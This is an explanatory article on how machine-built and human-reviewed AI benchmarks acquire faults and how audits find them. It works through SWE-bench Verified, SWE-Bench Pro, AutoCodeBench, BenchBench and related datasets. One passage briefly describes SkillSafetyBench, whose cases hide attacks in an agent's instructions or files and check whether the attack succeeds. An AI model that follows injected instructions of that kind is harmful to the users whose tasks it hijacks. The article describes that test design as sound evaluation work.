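Impossible and already completed tasks are a particular risk when a program builds tasks by combining parts. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) presents DigiWorld, a benchmark from Meta in which agents operate 15 simulated mobile apps. It combines 387 scenarios with different user data, visual themes and starting screens to produce more than 3.2 million configurations. If a scenario asks the agent to cancel a dentist's appointment, for example, the task is impossible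 when the user's calendar has no such appointment and already complete when the appointment has been cancelled. An automatic check therefore accepts a configuration only if the task is feasible, its data fit the rest of the app, and it isn't already complete. D'Oro and colleagues judged that three of ten other benchmarks of this type partly check their configurations in this way and the other seven don't.

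*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks for personal assistants, such as planning a conference visit using email, a calendar and notes. To detect non-determinism, it builds each task's environment twice from a clean state and compares the two builds. The comparison covers the full contents of files but only the titles of notes and reminders, so it would miss a difference in the text of a note.

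Of the 161 suitable items that Codex built for the comparison with BenchMeUp, 40 were duplicates. Comparing texts word for word finds only exact copies, so it misses cases where a puzzle generator produces the same puzzle twice with different names. Finding those duplicates requires comparing the puzzles' hidden states.

An empty expected result can be correct, since a database search may have no matches. But a program that always returns nothing would pass that test, so the item needs at least one other test with a non-empty expected result.

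Ambiguity is the hardest of the six to detect automatically. In SSLogic, where agents write families of logic puzzles, Liu and colleagues traced the causes of 44 rejections. Bugs in the code caused half, unsolvable puzzles or other faults caused 19, and ambiguous text caused three. The check finds ambiguity only when the reviewing agents happen to read the text differently, so the low count doesn't show that ambiguity is rare.

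### Discarding, repairing and quarantining

Discarding removes an item permanently, which makes sense if the item is an exact duplicate or has a fault that would take too much work to fix. The record of each discard should give the item's source or random seed, the check it failed and that check's output. Builders should also publish the number of discards by reason and difficulty, because readers otherwise see only the items that were kept.

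A repaired item goes through all the checks again. The record should include both versions, an explanation of the change, who or what made it, and the number of attempts. Scores on the old version don't carry over to the new one.

Quarantining an item means keeping it without counting it. This suits doubtful cases, such as an item that no model has solved. The item's record should include every result obtained on it, the reason it is suspect, and the evidence that would resolve the doubt, such as a solution by someone who hasn't seen the reference. Builders can then report scores with and without the quarantined items. If nobody reviews these items, quarantining them has the same effect on scores as discarding them.

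Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) come close to this practice in *BenchBench*. They had language models write 16,669 questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe and want). The scored set contains 14,893 of these questions. They also released the other 1,776 (10.7%), with models' answers and a flag for each suspected fault, so anyone can check whether the filter removed good questions.

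The filter probably removed some. Two people examined a sample drawn from across the quality levels, and at least one saw a fatal flaw in only 5 of 146 questions (3.4%). But the filter was stricter and also removed questions with lesser faults.

### Regenerating an item until it passes

Repair is risky when a machine repeats it until the item passes. In STAGE-Claw, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes each task along with its starting environment, hidden answer and verifier. A second agent checks whether all the parts are present, whether the environment can be rebuilt, whether the scoring is objective and whether the task is hard enough, then combines these verdicts into a score out of 100. The pipeline accepts tasks that score above 80 and returns the rest to the first agent with a diagnosis, up to a maximum number of attempts. Accepted tasks needed 2.67 repairs on average.

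Like CodeBenchGen's repair loop, this one stops as soon as a task passes, so a faulty task gets several chances to be accepted. Suppose 40 of 100 drafts are faulty, and the checker passes every sound draft and 10% of faulty ones. If the builders discard whatever fails, they accept 60 sound tasks and 4 faulty ones, so 6% of the accepted tasks are faulty. Now suppose they allow four attempts, and the revisions change the wording without fixing the fault. Each faulty task then has a 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% chance of passing, so about 14 are accepted, and 19% of the accepted tasks are faulty.

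The more faults the revisions fix, the lower the true figure would be. It could also be higher than in this example, because the author learns what the checker objects to and may remove only the part that caused the objection.

Using a single overall score is another weakness, because it can hide a problem with one property. If the four properties had equal weight and a warning earned half marks, a task with one warning would score 87.5 out of 100 and pass, even if the warning was about how the task is scored.

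People then reviewed 46 tasks that had come through the loop and excluded six (13%). With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 26%. These reviewers are a useful safeguard because they didn't help revise the tasks. An automatic pipeline could imitate this by including one check whose results the task author never sees. Builders could also record the number of attempts and compare fault rates between tasks that passed on the first attempt and tasks that needed several repairs.

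### How difficulty filters change the mix

Many builders also remove valid items that are too easy, because an item that all strong models solve is of little use for comparing them. For AutoCodeBench, Chou and colleagues took ten solutions to each problem from a weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, and dropped the problem if all ten passed. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of dropping it is p¹⁰, which is 60% for p = 0.95, 35% for p = 0.9 and 0.1% for p = 0.5. The rule therefore rarely removes a problem unless the model solves it very reliably.

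Even so, it removed 25.1% of the Python problems. The weaker model failed all ten attempts on 62% of the 3,920 problems in the finished benchmark.

The filter works less well in languages that the weaker model knows poorly, because that model fails easy problems there and they stay in the benchmark. This probably explains much of why Claude Opus 4 scored 80.3% in Elixir, a less common language, but only 40.3% in Python. The gap between these scores is therefore not a reliable measure of the model's relative skill in the two languages.

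Chou and colleagues also tracked scores through the filters on a sample of 3,600 problems in six languages.

| Model | All problems | After dropping easy ones | After a model's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% |
| o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% |

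The difficulty filter lowered every score by 18 to 23 points, and OpenAI's o3 overtook DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1 then reviewed the problems and rejected those whose tests didn't match their text, which raised every score by 5 to 7.5 points. We would expect this rise if faulty tests had been causing models to fail the rejected problems.

AutoCodeBench-Lite, a smaller version with 1,586 problems, instead selects problems by how many of the evaluated models solved them. Chou and colleagues dropped problems that fewer than two models had solved, then took the rest in order, starting with those solved by the fewest models. This removed both the hardest and the easiest problems. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 52.4% to 64.5%, and its lead over GPT-4o grew from 11.3 to 18.7 points. The languages also became less balanced, with 57 problems in JavaScript and 106 in Racket.

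Requiring two passes removes most impossible problems, since models rarely pass them. It also removes the hardest valid problems, so a later model that could solve them would get no credit. The benchmark ranks the same models it used to select problems, so part of the wider gap between the models may come from choosing problems on which they happened to differ.

In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) check whether each task is too easy or too hard. Their benchmark, SkillGenBench, tests whether a model can turn a code repository or a long document into a skill, a reusable package of instructions for another agent. A strong model such as GPT-5 first attempts each candidate task without a skill. The pipeline sends the task back for revision if the model passes at least 20% of the time without the source material, or at least 50% of the time with it.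 The pipeline then writes a reference skill and improves it using feedback from the tests. If an agent still fails with this skill, the task goes back as unrealistic or too hard.

A pass at this last step is weaker evidence than it seems that the task is solvable, because the reference skill may include an unstated requirement that the test feedback revealed.

Human reviewers kept 187 (27.6%) of the 678 candidates from this pipeline. They required moderate difficulty, a clear specification, a measurable result, sufficient test coverage, and consistent tests that don't leak the answer. The other 72% weren't all broken, since a sound task could be rejected for being too easy. But the automatic stages had already screened for difficulty and solvability, so reviewers evidently still did most of the selection. Zhou and colleagues revised rejected tasks where they could and discarded the rest.

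These filters favour tasks that a strong model usually fails without a skill. In the finished benchmark, an agent without a skill solved 13.8% of the repository tasks within three attempts. That figure is low partly because of how the builders chose the tasks, so it isn't a good estimate of how often agents need skills in ordinary work.

### Why faults collect among unsolved items

Models usually fail broken items, so these items make up a larger share of the unsolved ones than of the whole benchmark. Suppose 12% of items are broken, and models solve 5% of the broken items and 60% of the valid ones. Then 0.12 × 0.95 = 11.4% of all items are broken and unsolved, and 0.88 × 0.40 = 35.2% are valid and unsolved. The share of unsolved items that are broken is

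0.114 / (0.114 + 0.352) = 24%.

The share rises as models get better at the valid items, even though the benchmark hasn't changed.

| Valid items solved | Unsolved items that are broken |
|---|---|
| 30% | 16% |
| 60% | 24% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 95% | 72% |

An audit of a benchmark's hardest items should therefore find more faults than an audit of a random sample. OpenAI did find a high fault rate among the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

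Dropping easy items can also raise the share of broken items. If 12 of 100 items are broken and a filter removes 25 easy, valid ones, then 12 of the remaining 75 are broken, and the share rises from 12% to 16%.

Human reviewers checked six of AutoCodeBench's programming languages and judged 12.4% of the items invalid. In those languages, 33.1% of the items were not solved by any evaluated model. If no model solved any of the invalid items, those items would make up 37% of the unsolved ones. The actual share is probably lower, because a model can pass an invalid item by guessing what the tests require.

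In the first example, discarding every unsolved item would remove about three valid items for each broken one, and those valid items would be the hardest ones for the models. Quarantining unsolved items until someone has reviewed them avoids this loss.

### What the BenchBench filter removed

In BenchBench, six models wrote questions for nine tests, and two more contributed to one of them. A panel of ten or twelve models then answered all the questions. A filter removed questions with missing or malformed parts and those that a judging model considered ambiguous, poorly posed or wrongly answered.

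Filtering removed hard questions much more often than easy ones. The share removed rose from 4% at the easiest of five levels to 20% at the hardest. It was 8% for standard questions and 19% for those designed to exploit models' weaknesses. Sound hard questions are more difficult to write, so part of this difference probably reflects real flaws in the questions. But the judging model is also given some of the panel's answers. If most of the panel gets a hard question wrong in the same way, the judge may wrongly mark the stored answer as incorrect. The counts can't separate these explanations, so a sample of the removed hard questions would be worth reviewing first.

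Filtering changed the overall mix of difficulty levels only a little, because it kept most questions. The two hardest levels made up 29.8% of questions before filtering and 27.6% afterwards.

| Model that wrote the questions | Broken | Mean discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
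| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

"Broken" here means the filter removed the question. Discrimination is the correlation between getting a question right and scoring well on the other questions, so it measures how well a question separates strong models from weak ones. A negative value means weaker models tend to do better on that question. This can be a sign that the stored answer is wrong, because models that answer correctly are then marked wrong.

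The two columns correlate at about −0.62. Zheng and colleagues suggest that many question sets look hard because their questions are invalid or ambiguous, and that these sets therefore separate models poorly. This is plausible. They calculated discrimination only on questions that survived the filter, so the removed questions can't have lowered it directly.

The evidence for this relationship is thin, however. Even if there were no real relationship, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would appear by chance almost one time in five with only six models. Most of the correlation also comes from GPT-5 mini, and it weakens to about −0.15 without that model. Llama 4 Maverick has the second-highest discrimination despite a broken rate of 10.9%.

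A model's broken rate also varies by subject and language. For Llama 4 Maverick, it was 6.4% on computer science questions in English and 23.9% on those in Chinese. Benchmark builders should therefore test a model on the kind of item it will write before choosing it.

### Do models do better on items from their own family?

Models from the same developer often share training data and response patterns. One may interpret an ambiguous question the same way as the related model that wrote it, or apply the same unstated rule. If so, a benchmark written by one family of models would favour that family.

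In SSLogic, Liu and colleagues compared hand-written puzzles with new ones that DeepSeek-Chat had developed from them. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 59.1% of the originals and 65.7% of the new puzzles. They attribute this 6.6-point rise to the two models being from the same family. But the score of ByteDance's Doubao also rose, by 2.6 points, so the new puzzles were probably a little easier in general. That leaves about 4 points that might be due to the shared family.

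BenchBench gives a wider comparison on its English computer science test, where eight model families both wrote and answered questions. Five families scored between 0.7 and 2.6 points higher on their own questions, Grok showed almost no difference, Qwen scored 3.1 points lower, and Claude scored 9.1 points lower.

These gaps also depend on how hard each family's questions are. The panel did about 4 points worse on Qwen's questions than on the others, so Qwen's 3.1-point drop doesn't suggest a disadvantage. Subtracting the panel's gap from each family's leaves every family except Claude within about 1.2 points of zero. This adjustment is rough because the panel's averages cover only objectively graded questions. Claude still does about 6 points worse on its own questions, but it gave only 243 answers to them, so chance could explain a good part of the gap.

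AutoCodeBench used only DeepSeek models to write and review problems, so any bias could favour DeepSeek. To offset this, Chou and colleagues used a weaker DeepSeek model for the difficulty filter, which removes problems that suit that model. The scores in the earlier table are consistent with that effect, since DeepSeek-V3 lost more from the filter than o3 did. DeepSeek-R1 then gained the most from its own review (7.5 points), but Gemini 2.5 Pro (7.0) and o3 (6.8) gained nearly as much. Chou and colleagues conclude that their process may favour DeepSeek's models, but only slightly.

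However, their comparison begins after DeepSeek-V3 had written the problems, so it can't detect an advantage already present in them. Measuring that advantage would take a second set of problems, written by another company's model from the same code snippets. If DeepSeek's lead over other models shrank on the second set, the size of the drop would estimate the bias.

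## What does expert sign-off catch, and what does it miss?

Builders ask experts to judge whether a test requires something missing from the instruction, because the answer depends on what a reasonable reader would infer. The best-documented example of such a review is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked issues from Python projects. OpenAI organised a large review to build it in 2024 and had engineers re-examine part of it in 2026.

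### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench took its tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects and checked solutions with the developers' own tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that the library ignores an option called `copy` and asks whether they have missed something. To pass, a solution must make the library warn that the option is deprecated, in the exact words the developers agreed on in a discussion the model can't see.

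To remove such tasks, OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully, then used them to test the recruits. Three developers independently reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. They rated how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, each on a scale from 0 to 3. They could also report any other major problem.

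OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings for each question and dropped a task if either was 2 or 3, so one reviewer's objection was enough. It also dropped any task with another major problem. Reviewers objected to the issue description in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%, and OpenAI removed 68.3% of tasks in all. It chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so, including as many as possible of the tasks that would take more than an hour.

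This rule removes more faulty tasks than a majority vote does, but also more sound ones. Suppose each reviewer objects to 60% of faulty tasks and 10% of sound ones, independently of the others.

| Who must object | Faulty tasks removed | Sound tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 60% | 10% |
| At least two of three | 65% | 3% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 27% |

Losing sound tasks matters little when thousands of candidates are available. OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably too strict, and the scores of its model GPT-4o support this. The model's best result rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. If the new benchmark's 500 tasks are typical of those that passed the filter, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the removed tasks, so some of them were solvable.

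### What the 2026 re-audit found

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found that 59.4% of these tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable person or model.

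| Fault | Share of the 138 | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require particular implementation details ("narrow" tests) | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions the description doesn't mention ("wide" tests) | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The pylint task, whose tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the issue never names, has narrow tests.

In one task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the tests check more than the issue describes. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. The issue reports that the function misses x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The developers fixed this bug and two others in the same change, and their tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the bug in the issue but failed the tests for the other two.

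OpenAI chose the 138 tasks for their difficulty, and models usually fail broken tasks, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to all 500. At least 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty, since the re-audit found 82 faulty tasks and didn't cover the other 362. Choosing the hardest tasks was an efficient way to find faults, because a random sample of 138 would have included only about 23 of the 82.

### Why three reviewers missed these faults

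The pylint task passed review even though OpenAI had warned reviewers about this kind of fault. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* list tests that rely on a new function name missing from the issue as one of the most common problems. A single rating of 2 would have removed the task, so all three reviewers must have rated its tests 0 or 1.

OpenAI doesn't explain how this happened, but the order of the review suggests a reason. Reviewers studied the developers' pull request, which contains the change and a description of it, before they read the issue, and they could see the reference patch when they judged the tests. A test that imports `get_annotation` looks reasonable to someone who has just read a fix built around that function. The sympy pull request lists all three bugs, so tests for all three look reasonable too. OpenAI told reviewers not to read the discussion below the issue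 because the model wouldn't see it, but the model doesn't see the pull request either.

The rating scale may have added to the problem. Reviewers were to rate a task's tests 1 if the tests accepted most correct solutions but might miss "some unusual solutions", and tasks with that rating stayed in the benchmark. Whether a solution seems unusual depends on which solutions the reviewer can think of, and a reviewer who has just read the reference solution will probably think of that one first. Reviewers had time to get to know each project but weren't necessarily experts in it, so they may not have known what other solutions its code allowed.

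Some faults in a task become obvious only when a strong solver tries a different approach. In 2024, the best GPT-4o system failed two-thirds of the tasks in the finished benchmark, so a failed attempt was weak evidence that a task was faulty. By 2026, o3's repeated failures had identified 138 tasks worth checking, and its rejected patches showed other approaches.

Builders can get similar evidence by asking an engineer to solve each task from the issue alone, then running the tests on the result. This may cost less than it seems. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes, and that 45 would take more than an hour. Assuming the longest time in each band, and four hours for the 45 hardest tasks, solving all 500 once would take

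196 × 0.25 + 259 × 1 + 45 × 4 = 488 hours.

For comparison, *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the original review took about 2,265 hours, although it covered more than three times as many tasks. The 488 hours leave out the time to learn each project and to decide, when a solution fails, whether the solution or the test is wrong. Engineers also won't solve every task, and when they do, they may happen to choose the same approach as the reference solution. Blind solving therefore can't replace reading the tests, but it adds evidence that is not available from reading alone.

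Neither of OpenAI's reviews was well suited to finding false acceptances. In 2024, OpenAI asked reviewers specifically about tests that reject valid solutions, but tests that are easy to pass could come up only under a general question about other problems. In 2026, OpenAI examined tasks that o3 often failed, which was likely to miss tasks with weak tests because those are easier to pass. Yu and colleagues found remaining false acceptances when they added stronger tests to this benchmark.

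### How much do expert reviewers agree?

If reviewers judge the same items independently, builders can measure how often they agree. But the raw percentage is misleading when most items pass, because two reviewers who approved nearly everything without reading it would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

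Suppose two reviewers each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90. By chance, both would pass an item 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would reject it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so pₑ = 0.82. Then

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

The low kappa reflects a real weakness in the reviewers' agreement about which items to reject. They both pass 85 items, both reject five and disagree about ten. Each reviewer rejects ten items, but the other rejects only five of those. If each had passed half of the items instead, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

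Oliva and colleagues calculated a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, from the ratings that OpenAI published for SWE-bench. It also runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, but it allows any number of reviewers. Alpha was 0.41 for whether the tests were fair. They report two values for whether the issue was clear, 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another. All are well below 0.67, the minimum they consider reliable.

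They then tried the same kind of review themselves on 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar collection. The seven reviewers all had research training in software engineering and at least three years of professional experience. They spent a week studying OpenAI's published ratings and met regularly to discuss disagreements, and two of them reviewed each task. The work took seven weeks and about 882 person-hours, and alpha did not reach 0.67 in any week. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for the clarity of the issue, and from just below zero to 0.39 for the tests.

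Knowing the project seems to have helped the team agree about the tests. Agreement was highest in the first week, when many of the tasks came from a project they had already discussed at length, and lowest when they reached SQLGlot, a tool for translating database queries, which they didn't know well. Oliva and colleagues conclude that such reviews need people who work on the projects themselves. They also consider the questions inherently subjective. If they are right, there is a limit to how much more training can help.

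Reviewers who agree can still be wrong. If they all read the reference solution first and then judge the same unfair test to be reasonable, kappa will be high even though the test is still unfair.

### Using disagreement to choose what to revise

Three experts reviewed every item in *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 155 cases. In each case, a user gives an agent a harmless task, but the agent's instructions or files contain an attack. A verifier checks whether the attack worked.

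Each expert scored every case from 0 to 10 on six questions. Four were about the case, such as whether it preserved the original task and whether the attack was realistic. The other two were about whether the verifier could mistake harmless behaviour for a successful attack and whether it could miss variants of the unsafe behaviour. The experts also voted to accept, revise or exclude each case.

| Expert | Cases accepted without changes |
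|---|---|
| A | 117 (75.5%) |
| B | 130 (83.9%) |
| C | 144 (92.9%) |

At least two of the three experts cast the same vote on every case, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because when three people choose between two options, at least two must match. The experts could also vote "exclude", but B and C never did, so a three-way split was possible only when expert A did.

All three cast the same vote on 93 cases (60.0%). To see how much of this could be chance, suppose the experts had voted independently at the rates in the table, and count "revise" and "exclude" as one vote. They would then all have agreed on

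0.755 × 0.839 × 0.929 + 0.245 × 0.161 × 0.071 = 59.1%

of cases. The same correction as for kappa gives (0.600 − 0.591) / (1 − 0.591) = 0.02, so they agreed hardly more than chance would predict.

These votes were on first drafts, so they don't measure the quality of the finished benchmark. Jin and colleagues rechecked cases with low scores or disagreement and revised the attack, its setting or the verifier where necessary. OpenAI's rule, which drops a case after a single objection, would have removed at least 62 of the 155 cases. Revising them instead makes sense when each case takes a lot of work to build. But the final decision then depends on whoever settles the disagreements, and the first round of votes doesn't show how reliable those decisions are.

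### What a sample can show

To save money, many builders have experts check only a sample. If a share p of all items is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n contains no faulty items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Finding none therefore leaves every rate plausible, at 95% confidence, up to

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For a sample of 40, the limit is 7.2%.

| Items checked, with no faults found | Highest plausible fault rate |
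|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

This assumes that reviewers notice every fault in the items they check. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 40 is consistent with a fault rate of about 14%.

*SciCodePile* (Sun, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 200 scientific programming tasks taken from public code, with tests written by GPT-5.3-Codex. Two reviewers checked 40 randomly chosen tasks to see whether the tests covered the main requirements in the instruction, the reference solution passed and everything ran in the sandbox.

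The reviewers found no serious faults in the 40 tasks they sampled from the benchmark's 200. In 34 tasks, the tests matched the instruction fully. The other six (15%) had minor faults, such as missing edge cases or checks that were too lenient. Across the whole benchmark, the rate of minor faults could plausibly be between 7% and 29%. As many as 12 of the 200 tasks (6%) could have serious faults, and a sample of 40 could still plausibly include none of them. This limit is slightly lower than the one in the table because the sample covers a fifth of the benchmark.

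A few of the 40 sampled tasks also needed small repairs, such as adding a missing import. Sun and colleagues mention a manual review of all 200 tasks but give detailed results only for the sample. If the other 160 did not get the same check, some of them probably need similar repairs.

They report that the two reviewers agreed on 38 of the 40 tasks, with a kappa of about 0.92. These figures are inconsistent if both reviewers put about 85% of tasks in the top category. Chance agreement would then be 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and kappa would be (0.95 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.80, which is still good agreement.

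The sample doesn't show why the models' scores are so low. The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.4-mini, solved only 12.3% of the tasks on its first attempt. The tasks may be difficult, or the tests may check for requirements that the instructions don't state. Reviewers who compare the tests with the instructions can overlook such requirements, as the SWE-bench reviewers did. Having a scientist solve even ten of the tasks without seeing the reference would help distinguish these explanations.

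### Showing reviewers a model's opinion

An AI model's assessment may also influence reviewers. When Chou and colleagues had annotators check AutoCodeBench, they showed them DeepSeek-R1's assessment alongside each problem and its tests. The annotators judged 87.6% of the items valid.

The assessment may have saved time and pointed out problems that the annotators would have missed. But DeepSeek-R1 had already rejected the items it considered faulty, so its comments on the rest were presumably mostly favourable. An annotator unsure about unfamiliar code might well accept the model's opinion. If so, 87.6% is too high, and the review was least likely to correct the model's mistakes.

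Builders could measure how an AI assessment affects reviewers' judgments by hiding it for a random half of the items and comparing the results. They could also show it only after reviewers have formed their own view of an item, as OpenAI did with engineers in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro.

### How much human work does automation save?

Checking an item usually takes an expert less time than writing one. von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, estimate the saving for tasks in which a model writes the server side of a web application. Each scenario needs an instruction, tests that check whether the application works, and exploits, which are programs that attack it to check whether it is secure. They put the work at three hours if an expert writes a scenario by hand and 15 minutes if an expert only checks one that the pipeline has written:

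180 minutes / 15 minutes = 12.

The new benchmark's 40 scenarios would take 10 hours of human work instead of 120. The pipeline itself takes about two hours and costs less than $4 per scenario. It uses GPT-5 to write the tests and exploits, and accepts an exploit only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of the application and fails against a secure one.

The twelvefold saving assumes one 15-minute check per scenario. If three experts each checked every scenario for 15 minutes, the saving would be fourfold, and any time spent on repairs would reduce it further. Oliva and colleagues' reviewers took 20 to 40 minutes per task and still often disagreed. However, they had to understand large existing projects, whereas these applications are written from scratch. Von Arx and colleagues report a manual analysis of six of the new benchmark's 40 scenarios, and they acknowledge that their reviewers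 often disagreed about whether the exploits were thorough enough.

Von Arx and colleagues tested the pipeline more extensively on the 28 scenarios of BaxBench, an earlier benchmark by security experts. The pipeline wrote new tests and exploits for these scenarios, and the researchers inspected all 71 exploits by hand and found only one unsound. Because the sample is small, the pipeline's true rate of unsound exploits could plausibly be as high as 8%. They also found that attacks designed to exhaust a server's memory or processing power were often unfair, in both the experts' set and the pipeline's, because the instructions didn't specify how much traffic the application had to handle. They left these attacks out of their main results.

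Experts who inspect an exploit can see that it is unfair, but not which other exploits are missing. Von Arx and colleagues looked for gaps by running the experts' exploits and the pipeline's on the same 2,227 working applications. The pipeline's exploits reported vulnerabilities in more than twice as many applications as the experts' did, partly because they tried more kinds of attack. But they missed 164 applications that the experts' exploits had caught, mostly because they didn't check whether passwords were stored as plain text.

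The same comparison revealed mistakes in BaxBench that its expert authors had missed. The two sets of functional tests gave the same result for 80.9% of the applications. When von Arx and colleagues examined the scenarios with the most disagreement, they found two incorrect tests and two ambiguous instructions in BaxBench.

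## Can AI auditors find the faults that remain?

An AI auditor is a language model, usually with tools for running code, that examines a finished item and reports faults. It costs much less than a panel of engineers and can check a whole benchmark, including items that people have already approved. But it misses some faults and reports others that don't exist. Both problems appeared in 2026, when two groups audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and had engineers check the tasks that AI had flagged.

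### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's July 2026 audit began with an automated filter that checked each task's instruction, its tests and models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 tasks (39%) as possibly broken, which then went through two separate reviews.

In the first review, investigator agents based on Codex worked inside each task's repository, where they could run the tests and study why models had failed. After several independent investigations of each task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgement. This process classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In the second review, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 (34.1%) broken.

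The two reviews also differed in which faults they found. The engineers' fault categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often gave a task several faults. The largest difference was in low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). One possible reason is that over-strict tests reject patches, which an agent can then investigate, while a low-coverage test just produces a pass.

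Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so any faults in them went unnoticed. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Models must still have passed some of the broken tasks, because the best pass rate at the time was 80.3%.

### The October repair

In October 2026 Dan and colleagues, of Scale AI and Reflection AI, released a corrected version, V2. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded another 89, for a total of 480 (66%).

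Two AI audits guided much of this work. In the artifact audit, a model compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference patch without running anything, and a person reviewed the model's flags. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the failure audit, four agent setups attempted every task, and a model judged whether the agent or the task had caused each failure. This audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the artifact audit had missed.

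One of the 54 came from vuls, a security scanner. When an app's name is unreadable, the program should use the name of the app's folder instead. Two agent setups did this and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample" because the reference patch removes the ".app" ending.

The artifact audit flagged only 15 of the 54 tasks (28%) that the failure audit flagged. This suggests that neither audit finds nearly all the faults, though the 28% doesn't measure the artifact audit's accuracy, because the two audits look for partly different faults.

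Twenty-three engineers then checked every flag, each working in a programming language they use professionally. This took 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task. Under their rule, an instruction had to state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the patch implements it. They never edited a test to agree with an instruction, because weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. So they could repair a gap in an instruction, but they usually had to discard a task with faulty tests.

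| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instruction gives away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The verifier or environment decides the grade | 228 | 19 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |
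| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 66% figure overstates how many tasks had a serious fault. Most of the 228 verifier repairs changed only the grading files, for instance to stop a run from testing a whole repository. Without those repairs and the miscellaneous row, 231 tasks (32%) remain, which is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two groups may not have picked the same tasks.

### What the flags got wrong

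The engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks (22.5%). In 26 of these, the auditor had flagged the instruction for giving away the solution, which is more than the 22 tasks the table lists under this fault. How much an instruction may reveal is a matter of degree, and the engineers' rule requires it to state every new behaviour that the tests check. An auditor can probably mistake such a statement for a leak.

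The audits also missed many faults. Flags that the engineers had confirmed led to only 25 of the 119 repairs for an unstated requirement, and a final review of the whole benchmark led to the other 94. The flags also led to the 22 discarded tasks, so they account for 47 of the 141 corrections, or a third. Most of the repairs were short additions, such as an exact value or message, so some of the missed faults may have been minor.

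An earlier round shows that many faulty tasks can pass an AI audit. A previous automated audit flagged 387 tasks, partly for mismatches between instructions and tests. Engineers revised those tasks and audited them again until about 700 of the 731 passed. The later audits still flagged 200, and the engineers confirmed most of those faults, so more than 100 faulty tasks must have passed the earlier audit.

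### Solving the repaired task blind

Dan and colleagues tested each repaired instruction by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, write a solution from the new text alone. The repair went into V2 only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

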